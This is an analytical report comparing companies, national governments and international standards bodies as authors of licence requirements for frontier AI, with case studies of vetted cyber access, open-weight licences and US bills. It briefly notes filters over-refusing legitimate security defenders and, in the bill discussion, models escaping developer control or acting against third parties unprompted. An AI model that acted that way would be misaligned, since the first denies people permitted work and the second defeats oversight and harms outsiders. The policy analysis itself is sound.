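# Who should set the licence requirements for advanced AI models: companies, national governments or an international standards body

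## What a licence for an advanced AI model is, and who could set its terms

A licence is permission to do something that the law, or the owner of a system, otherwise forbids. Governments license driving, medicine and firearms. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI executives have called for licences for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of these licences would apply to the models' developers and others to their users. In both cases, somebody has to set the licence requirements, which are the conditions that a person, company or model must meet to get a licence.

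Companies, national governments or an international standards body could write the licence requirements for advanced AI models. The companies that sell the models already set rules for their customers. National governments write most of the licence requirements that people encounter in daily life. An international standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations agree on technical documents, could write one set of requirements for every country.

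In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital's security engineer has to find the weak points in its network before an intruder does. She wants to use a model with strong hacking skills that can read the software behind a patient-record system, find a flaw and write code proving that an attacker could exploit it. An extortionist would want the same model for much the same abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) cites this overlap to explain why the company's generally available models block most cyber work. The engineer therefore needs someone's permission, and the licence requirements determine how long she waits for it and whether the extortionist can get it too.

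### Licences, certificates, registrations and contracts

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes a definition under which products and activities are unlawful until whoever wants to develop, sell or use them "has proven otherwise", and treats licensing and outright prohibition as two aspects of the same approach. Under liability law, by contrast, anyone may act, and the courts step in after harm occurs.

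Under the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, a permit, certificate, approval, registration or charter is a "license" if a federal agency grants it. Licensing includes suspending, revoking and changing a permission as well as granting one. A company's approval of a customer falls outside the definition, because only an authority of the US government counts as an agency.

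In ordinary use, "certificate" and "licence" differ more. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Data on certifications and licenses (CPS)*, a non-governmental body issues a certification, while a government agency awards a licence, which gives legal authority to work in an occupation. If the hospital engineer holds a certificate in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses), that is evidence that she can do the work. The certificate becomes a licence requirement only when a law or a company turns away everyone who lacks it.

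Registration requires developers to hand over information about their models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national databases to which developers would report each qualifying frontier model before deployment, including its size, the computing power used to train it and the results of any safety evaluations. They rule out licensing conditions and mandatory standards. Their scheme still resembles licensing in some ways, since they would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for non-compliance and require third-party users to check that a model is registered. It differs from a licence because no official judges whether the model is safe enough to release.

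Terms of service are a contract, and the part that lists forbidden uses is the usage policy. A company that finds a breach can close the account or sue, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Some companies go further and practise vetted access, which means they open a model or capability only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. This is still a contract in form, but for the hospital engineer it works as a user licence, a permission to use an advanced model, because she cannot do the work until the company approves her.

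An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, comes with a different kind of licence. This copyright licence sets the terms on which people may copy and adapt the model, and sometimes includes clauses against harmful uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) points out that the copyright rules for AI systems are uncertain. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, have metadata that lists their training datasets, so a downloader often cannot tell whether the terms on the data conflict with the terms on the model. This kind of licence also involves no check on who downloads the model.

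### What can be licensed

A regulator can require licences at several stages of an AI model's development and release. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (acquiring the hardware, training and deployment) and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how each might be licensed. Microsoft, which supplied the computing hardware for ChatGPT, would need a licence approving its high-performance data centres for training models. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a frontier model in one of those approved centres, then for a deployment licence to offer the finished model to customers. This last licence is a release approval, which permits a developer to make a particular model available.

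Smith also describes a single licence that a developer must obtain before work begins and maintain throughout, and a deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. The argument for starting early is that a rival state could steal a model trained in a poorly secured data centre, and a check at release would come too late to prevent the theft. This is a good argument for licensing data centres and developers, but it doesn't help decide what the hospital engineer should have to prove.

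Recent proposals and rules apply at different points on this chain. The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to need a training licence for any model that would take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. In the US Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issue permits to laboratories for "advanced" work. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's secretary could define "advanced" and change the threshold as the technology develops. Britain's financial regulator has addressed deployers, who make a model available to users whether or not they trained it. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, it warned technology firms building AI agents for financial services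 that calling themselves providers does not remove the need for authorisation.

The choice of whom to license determines who has to get approval. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Claude Mythos, the company's family of models with the strongest hacking skills, in the background. A hospital's security team would receive a list of suggested patches but could not prompt the model for an attack. An engineer who needs only the patches does not need approval herself, because the maker of the product has to obtain it. If she wants to direct the model herself, she needs a user licence.

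### Setting, issuing and enforcing

Every licence involves three jobs: writing the requirements (setting), deciding who has met them (issuing) and punishing breaches (enforcing). A single body can do all three, but it doesn't always, although people often speak of "the regulator" as if it did.

For the hospital engineer in late 2026, a company sets nearly all the terms. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. To get it, the hospital must give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, logins must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will not be allowed. Anthropic aims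 to decide within two days.

The engineer would need Red Team Access to mount a full authorised attack on the hospital's systems. Only organisations can get this access, so her employer would have to name its testing team, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as testers' certificates or a redacted report of earlier work. Anthropic aims to process applications within two weeks, but heavy demand has made the wait longer. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

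Even here the work is partly shared. Anthropic accepts a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as proof of a serious security programme. A committee of national delegations has therefore indirectly written one way of meeting a company's requirement. The highest level of access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member at that level, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, would also allow a third party managing the process, instead of the developer, to run the identity and background checks and grant or deny access.

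Governments can also adopt requirements set by an international standards body, with each state deciding whether to make them binding. An international standard is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. A statute can make a standard binding by naming it, which is known as reference in law. For example, several jurisdictions, including Australia, Japan and the EU, have written ISO 13485:2016, a standard for the manufacture of medical devices, into their legislation.

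### The AI Driver's Licence

One proposal assigns all three jobs and makes a case for who should set the requirements. *The AI Driver's Licence*, which the user Joshua W posted on the forum LessWrong when OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the strongest models, starts from a 2023 call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale, but it would license users instead of developers. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would study safety and ethics online, pass an online test and show a valid ID, which Joshua W expects to take five to twelve hours in all. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Governments would audit those organisations and check that deployers turn away unlicensed customers, with penalties for users and deployers who break the rules.

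The post reaches this design by comparing four existing schemes: the terms that users accept on Hugging Face, a research-ethics certificate from the training provider CITI, the British driving licence and the Swiss firearm licence. Some institutions require the CITI certificate before they will share patient data with researchers.

| Scheme | Sets | Issues | Enforces | Cost | Time to get | Valid for |
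|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face terms | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Free | 42 minutes if read, otherwise about 1 | Permanent |
| CITI certificate | CITI | CITI | The organisation that demands it | Free (university pays) | About 5 hours | 5 years |
| UK driving licence | Government | Government | Police and a government agency | About $2,000 with lessons | 3–6 months | Permanent |
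| Swiss firearm licence | Federal government | Police | Local police | About $56 | Weeks to months | Mostly 5 years |
| Proposed AI licence | International body | Independent organisations | Local government | Low | 5–12 hours | Permanent, unless new models force a reassessment |

These figures are the post's own and are rough (a British driver, for instance, has to renew at 70), but they show that the proposed licence has little in common with the one it is named after. In cost, effort and form of examination, it is close to the CITI certificate, which is awarded for completing a course that teaches well-meaning researchers to handle data properly.

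The post names malicious use as one of the two risks its scheme would reduce most, yet it leaves out background checks, arguing that they would make the licence slower to get, more expensive and less popular. It also prefers a single licence for all advanced systems to several classes of licence. The hospital engineer would pass the test, but so would a patient extortionist, who could then use the same models. Anthropic's rules depend instead on who the applicant works for, what the work is and, at the higher level, who authorised it. The post does expect a register of licence holders to help investigators after misuse, and this might deter some people because they would have to show their real ID.

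The licence's scope is also awkward. The post would apply it to systems in the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which the post says covers applications in fields such as healthcare, transport and law enforcement. But the engineer's model is dangerous because of a skill that is the same in any field. The post acknowledges that the category may need another look.

The post considers whether industry, government or independent organisations should set the requirements, and says that government has some part in all three arrangements. It uses a test from Chang Ma, who holds that self-regulation is preferable when the government's lack of inside information outweighs the harm from monopoly and the harm to outsiders. Ma concluded that the technology sector needs a mixture of self-regulation and government regulation, with government in the stronger position. The post nonetheless concludes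 that an international body should set the requirements. It argues that this would save governments money, because they would not each have to assemble experts to do the same work. It also says that the requirements would stay up to date, and that their greater uniformity would make them easier for users and deployers to follow.

The claim about cost is plausible, though the post gives no figure for the saving. Uniformity depends on governments because, according to the post, each would still have to put the requirements into law and could change them in the process. The claim about keeping up to date is the weakest. A central body has to revise its text only once, but it also has to get its members to agree, and the post gives no evidence that this is quicker than a government acting alone.

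Critics add two tests, accountability and enforceability. Accountability concerns who answers for a bad requirement. A committee might write arbitrary rules to satisfy pressure groups, or rules that mainly protect established firms from competitors. In an international body, foreign governments, including hostile ones, would also have a say in what software a citizen may use. A national parliament could reject or amend the requirements, but each amendment would reduce the uniformity that was one reason for having a central body.

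The post partly admits that the scheme would be hard to enforce. It warns that users could turn to AI systems abroad, and that expensive or cumbersome rules could push the industry into a black market or into countries without such rules. The whole scheme relies on a deployer to check licences before allowing access. An open-weight model running on the extortionist's own computer has no such deployer, whoever wrote the requirements.

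## The case for letting companies set the requirements

In late 2026, the companies that sell advanced models write most of the requirements that users have to meet. Every customer accepts a usage policy. Anthropic, for instance, forbids extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails), even for customers it has approved for hacking work. These policies also apply to government customers, which led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

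Companies back these policies with filters that block suspicious requests, but the filters stop defenders as well as attackers. Many defenders have met high refusal rates on frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Companies offer these defenders vetted access as a remedy. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes a refusal from Claude that came with a link to an application form. Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use" work a few days later.

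The best-known example began in April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company decided against a general release. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that the project's members would move into the highest level of its Cyber Verification Program, to which any organisation can apply.

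Biology has similar arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company sells GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, only to organisations it judges eligible, which since September 2026 can be anywhere in the world. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme for biological work on the company's general models. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic says that its Claude Fable models block professional biology and drug-development queries, and that it is working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists.

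### Applying to OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue is for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for it. Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks or advanced research into vulnerabilities. Any employee can start an organisation's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it.

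OpenAI checks the identity of the person applying and basic facts about the business. It may also ask what security work the applicant does, what it wants to use the models for and which accounts it will use. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion favours a firm that protects thousands of customers over a small hospital that protects itself.

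The level of access matters a great deal for the most dangerous work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red access, completed 95.0%. A Blue licence therefore adds almost nothing for these tasks, although it does remove filters that get in the way of ordinary defensive work. Even users with Red access need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

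OpenAI's contract for the programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, puts most of the risk on the customer. The customer warrants that its application is true, must report any material change, and may not share or resell access without written consent. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions, all "in its sole discretion". If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on its liability does not apply. Government bodies that cannot lawfully accept that clause are exempt. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

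### Why companies might be the right authors

The companies' best argument is that they learn what their models can do before anyone else does. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A legislator could hardly have written a requirement for that ability, because almost nobody outside the company and its partners knew about it. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after safety testing revealed critical hacking abilities. In both cases, the company that found the danger was also the first able to restrict it.

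Developers also know their models' weaknesses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a translation model that gets many words wrong. It may do no harm on holiday, but it could be dangerous with medical or legal documents. A statute written for broad categories of risk will struggle to separate these uses, whereas the developer knows the error rate and can restrict the riskier uses in the licence.

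Companies are also likely to see misuse first, because customers' requests pass through their systems. Anthropic requires most organisations in its cyber programme to let it retain their data so it can look for abuse, and it can act on what it finds without going to court. Some enforcement is automatic. An organisation with Red Team Access through Anthropic's developer console can have up to 75 users, and if it exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number comes down. Before a licensing agency could act, it would have to learn of the breach, quite possibly from the company.

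Finally, a company can apply one policy in every country where it sells. Project Glasswing reached more than fifteen countries without a treaty or fifteen sets of regulations. However, policies differ between companies because each developer writes its own.

Most of these arguments support having companies enforce the requirements. Companies could use their logs and their power to close accounts just as well if a government or a standards body had written the requirements. Only the first argument, about companies' knowledge of their models, bears directly on who should set them, and it is strongest in the weeks after a new ability appears. Anthropic itself suggested that, in the medium term, "an independent, third-party body" might be the ideal place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

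There are few precedents to settle the matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found few attempts at self-governance, mostly because powerful technologies with both civilian and harmful uses are rare.

### Licences on open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer log how people use the model or cut off their access. It can still attach a behavioural-use licence, a copyright licence that forbids certain uses. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued for these licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They argued that ethical guidelines are unenforceable and that legislation lags behind technology, partly because policymakers often lack direct experience of computing. Developers can use a licence at once and base its terms on their own view of how people should use their models.

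Developers quickly adopted licences with behavioural clauses. McDuff and colleagues examined 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face. The share using Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), the most common family with such clauses, rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024. Only the permissive Apache licence was more common.

These figures exaggerate how many developers deliberately chose these licences. A few prominent releases, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, drove much of the growth, and anyone who adapts a model released under one of these licences has to pass on its restrictions. When McDuff and colleagues counted downloads instead of repositories, RAIL fell to fourth place because some of the most popular models did not use it.

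McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Fewer restricted medical or military uses, and few banned producing malware. One of the four developers they interviewed said that licensing was "not our expertise". The researchers recommended a common core with optional clauses, which developers could assemble with a simple tool.

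Their study measured adoption, not how often users break the terms or owners sue them. Contractor and colleagues warned from the start that the owner has to detect a violation and then bring a claim for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. A large company might do this against another company, but a volunteer who has released a model for free is unlikely to pursue an anonymous user abroad.

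### Ma's test of self-regulation

Chang Ma's test, which the AI Driver's Licence post borrows, rests on an economic model published in 2020. In the model, producers sell to consumers and the industry's total output harms others. Somebody should therefore limit output, and the right limit depends on how much consumers value the product and how much harm it does. The government does not know either precisely. An industry body knows more, but it works for its members, so it has a reason to restrict output further and push up prices. It also has little reason to count harm to people outside the industry.

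Ma's condition for preferring self-regulation can be written as

I > M + E

where I is the loss from the government's lack of information, M is the loss from the industry's monopoly power and E is the harm to outsiders. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the government's ignorance would cost society 10, monopoly pricing 4 and harm to outsiders 3. Self-regulation wins by 10 to 7. If the harm to outsiders rises to 8, government regulation wins by 12 to 10. In the mixture of the two that Ma recommends, the industry body deals with harm that its members do to one another, and the government corrects the distortions that this body creates.

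Nobody has credibly estimated these terms for AI, but there is evidence about some of them. The information gap was very large when Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do. The harm to outsiders could also be very large, because patients whose records an extortionist steals have no contract with an AI company. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime of all kinds might already cost the world around $500 billion a year.

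The rules on products are an example of monopoly power. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5. It also decides whether other firms may build security products on its restricted models, and it must approve each product separately. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. There is a good safety reason for this, since an extortionist could get the same access through such a product. But it also means that Anthropic sets the entry requirements for its possible competitors.

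Ma points out that restricting output to raise prices can also reduce harm, although the reduction may be the wrong size. A company that reserves a hacking model for a few large customers protects the public from some attackers but leaves smaller hospitals without the tool.

The model fits individual AI companies imperfectly. Van Koten defines a self-regulatory organisation as a non-governmental body that its members own and run, with power to make and enforce rules for them. Anthropic's cyber programme governs Anthropic's customers but does not bind OpenAI. The industry body Ma describes would take account of the damage that one developer's carelessness does to the others, but a single company has much less reason to. However, competing companies have less power to raise prices than an industry body acting for all of them.

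Ma's three terms also leave out politics. In the rival model in *Allocating Law-Making Powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007), self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient as populism and political polarisation increase. Someone who expects governments to write AI rules for electoral reasons could therefore prefer company rules even when the information gap is modest.

### How much outside evaluators can learn

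Companies' knowledge of their models is a weaker reason to let them set the requirements if outsiders can study the models too. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards. Anthropic goes further with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

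With this access, a government can learn what a model is able to do, and so roughly how much harm it could cause. The access is less useful for estimating the other quantity in Ma's model, the product's value to legitimate users. To set a sensible requirement, a regulator needs to know how many genuine defenders the filters turn away and what those defenders were trying to do. The companies hold those records. OpenAI's figures on completed requests count prompts in a test that OpenAI designed and ran, so they don't measure how many hospitals gave up on using the model.

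The companies also created some of the gap themselves. Anthropic at first bound its Glasswing partners to confidentiality, but later let them share their findings with other firms, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. A law requiring disclosure could have achieved the same thing without making the government responsible for setting requirements.

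Companies have gaps in their knowledge too. An AI developer can check a passport and a business registration, but a government knows more about criminal networks and about which systems are critical to the country. Anthropic brings in the US government to review applicants for its highest level of access, and OpenAI's contract forbids helping "sanctioned entities", which the company can identify only from government lists. Outside access to models reduces the companies' knowledge advantage without eliminating it, and the remaining advantage is a better argument for consulting companies than for letting them decide.

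### Limits agreed between companies

Companies could also agree on requirements for one another. This would be closer to Ma's industry body, and it would address whether a developer should build a more capable model at all, which vetted access does not. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Each limit would in effect be a licence requirement for developers, although no authority would issue the licence.

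The proposed measure, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stanciuc (2026) had covered his call for shared limits a week earlier in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A lower score means better prediction.

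OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments at each step. OpenAI's models began to solve unsolved mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), he prefers perplexity because he thinks ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and developers can game them.

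Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's own scores, but he raised serious objections to relying on perplexity. Each developer tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.8 at another. Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A developer at the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

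His figures support the second objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit set at that loss would have treated them the same. Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once.

Even with a better measure, the agreement would still have to be enforced. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", but their essay names no outside verifier. Kaplan's reply does mention evaluators working inside the companies. Pachocki worries that a company that slows down alone leaves the future to those that do not, so every serious developer needs to join the agreement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would find this difficult. OpenAI also expects models from around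 the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, and not all of their makers would take part.

Competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public remarks are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Future plaintiffs would have much stronger evidence if rivals had negotiated a written limit.

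The subscribers' complaint alleges the harm that Ma's monopoly term represents. If all the sellers hold back together, customers get a weaker product and have nowhere else to go. The risk is real even if the sellers' motive is safety, because a limit that suits today's leading companies could also protect their position. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) describes a theoretical result by the economists DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty that government oversight can largely offset the market power of a self-regulating industry, even if the government is the less efficient overseer.

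Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Either a waiver or guidance would involve the government. Although a company can set requirements for its own customers by itself, companies probably need some assurance from the government before they set requirements for one another.

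### The hospital engineer under company rules

For the hospital engineer, OpenAI's rules would work much as Anthropic's do. Her hospital's administrator would apply to Daybreak, and Blue access would help her sort through suspected flaws and test patches. Blue access would not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, and it would rarely get her a working exploit. She would need Red access for that. Her hospital would then have to accept open-ended liability for claims that arise if anyone misuses its credentials, and its lawyers may take longer to review that clause than OpenAI takes to review the application.

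If the hospital has no testing team and hires a specialist firm, Anthropic expects the firm to apply instead. The firm then needs a second approval to work for clients. A hospital that wants to use both companies' models must complete both procedures, which have different forms and security conditions.

Company requirements would be harder for the extortionist to meet than the AI Driver's Licence, which he could get by passing a test. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, he would need a convincing organisation that attests to background checks on its staff and can show evidence of earlier security work. Stealing an approved hospital's login might work better. The risk of such theft is one reason Anthropic makes customers replace access keys every week and OpenAI requires individual users to have hardware security keys. If that also failed, he could still use an open-weight model, whose licence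 would be unlikely to stop him.

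## The case for national governments

A company's rules bind only its customers. If Anthropic turns an extortionist away, he can ask another seller without breaking any law. A legislature can make it an offence for anyone to release or use a model without a licence, including people who never signed a contract. Inspectors can then demand documents that a company would rather withhold, and courts can fine or imprison offenders.

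A national statute also eases the competitive pressure on a developer that would otherwise slow down alone, because it puts every developer in the country under the same requirement on the same day. It also avoids the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not an agreement between competitors.

Governments have more reason than companies to count harm to outsiders, the E in Ma's test, because some of the people harmed can vote. A patient whose stolen records are for sale has little influence on her own, and elections depend on many issues besides AI. Still, a minister who ignores a wave of attacks on hospitals may lose office, while the developer may lose very little if its own customers stay. Foreign patients cannot vote, so a national government may neglect them much as a company would.

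Governments can also use classified information. US law keeps much of the physics of nuclear weapons secret, so a developer cannot by itself compile a full test of whether its model would help someone build a bomb. In 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for nuclear questions developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American stockpile. However, developers will struggle to meet or contest requirements that are kept secret from them. In August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), five Democratic senators pressed the Trump administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security.

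One of those senators, Adam Schiff of California, blames Congress for leaving technology companies to regulate themselves over the past decade, and counts social media as a continuing failure (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). This is a good argument against leaving everything to companies, but it supports Congress less well, because Congress had the power to act on social media throughout that decade and mostly did not.

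### From Altman's testimony to the 2025 bill

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for such a system. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of their data and report incidents.

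Congress did not enact the framework, and the idea lost favour. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill, U.S. Senate (2024) S. 5616, to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how international meetings turned from safety towards investment and adoption, while a narrower consensus formed that developers should write and publish their own safety frameworks.

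Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have set up a programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to test systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that released such a system without taking part would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have had to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

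Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the wider economy. At the time, Dario Amodei was urging Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a disclosure rule is milder than Hawley's bills and closer to a registry than to a licence.

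### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

American politicians returned to the subject in autumn 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two stronger proposals followed in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

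*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two bills with a third, the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and what has to happen before a release. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, differs from them more sharply.

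| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the company | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| What someone must show | The developer must win approval before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
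| Who can stop a release | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary licence. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that checks AI developers against set requirements, would evaluate the model. The developer would have the burden of proof, so an inconclusive evaluation would be a reason to keep the model off the market.

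The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Testing before internal deployment matters because a company may use a new model for its own research for months before any customer sees it, and the model could be stolen or escape the company's control in that time.

The government would set the requirements, and some would go well beyond testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models for the Commerce Department, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits has a similar aim, but under the SAFE AI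 Act a company could not abandon the limits when a rival pulled ahead.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Even a hospital that had never been a customer could therefore claim against a developer whose model broke into its network unprompted, which it could not do under the company's terms of service.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They also intend the requirements as a floor that states can exceed, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months, until December 2028 if Congress passed the bill in June 2027. Hashim and colleagues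 regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem.

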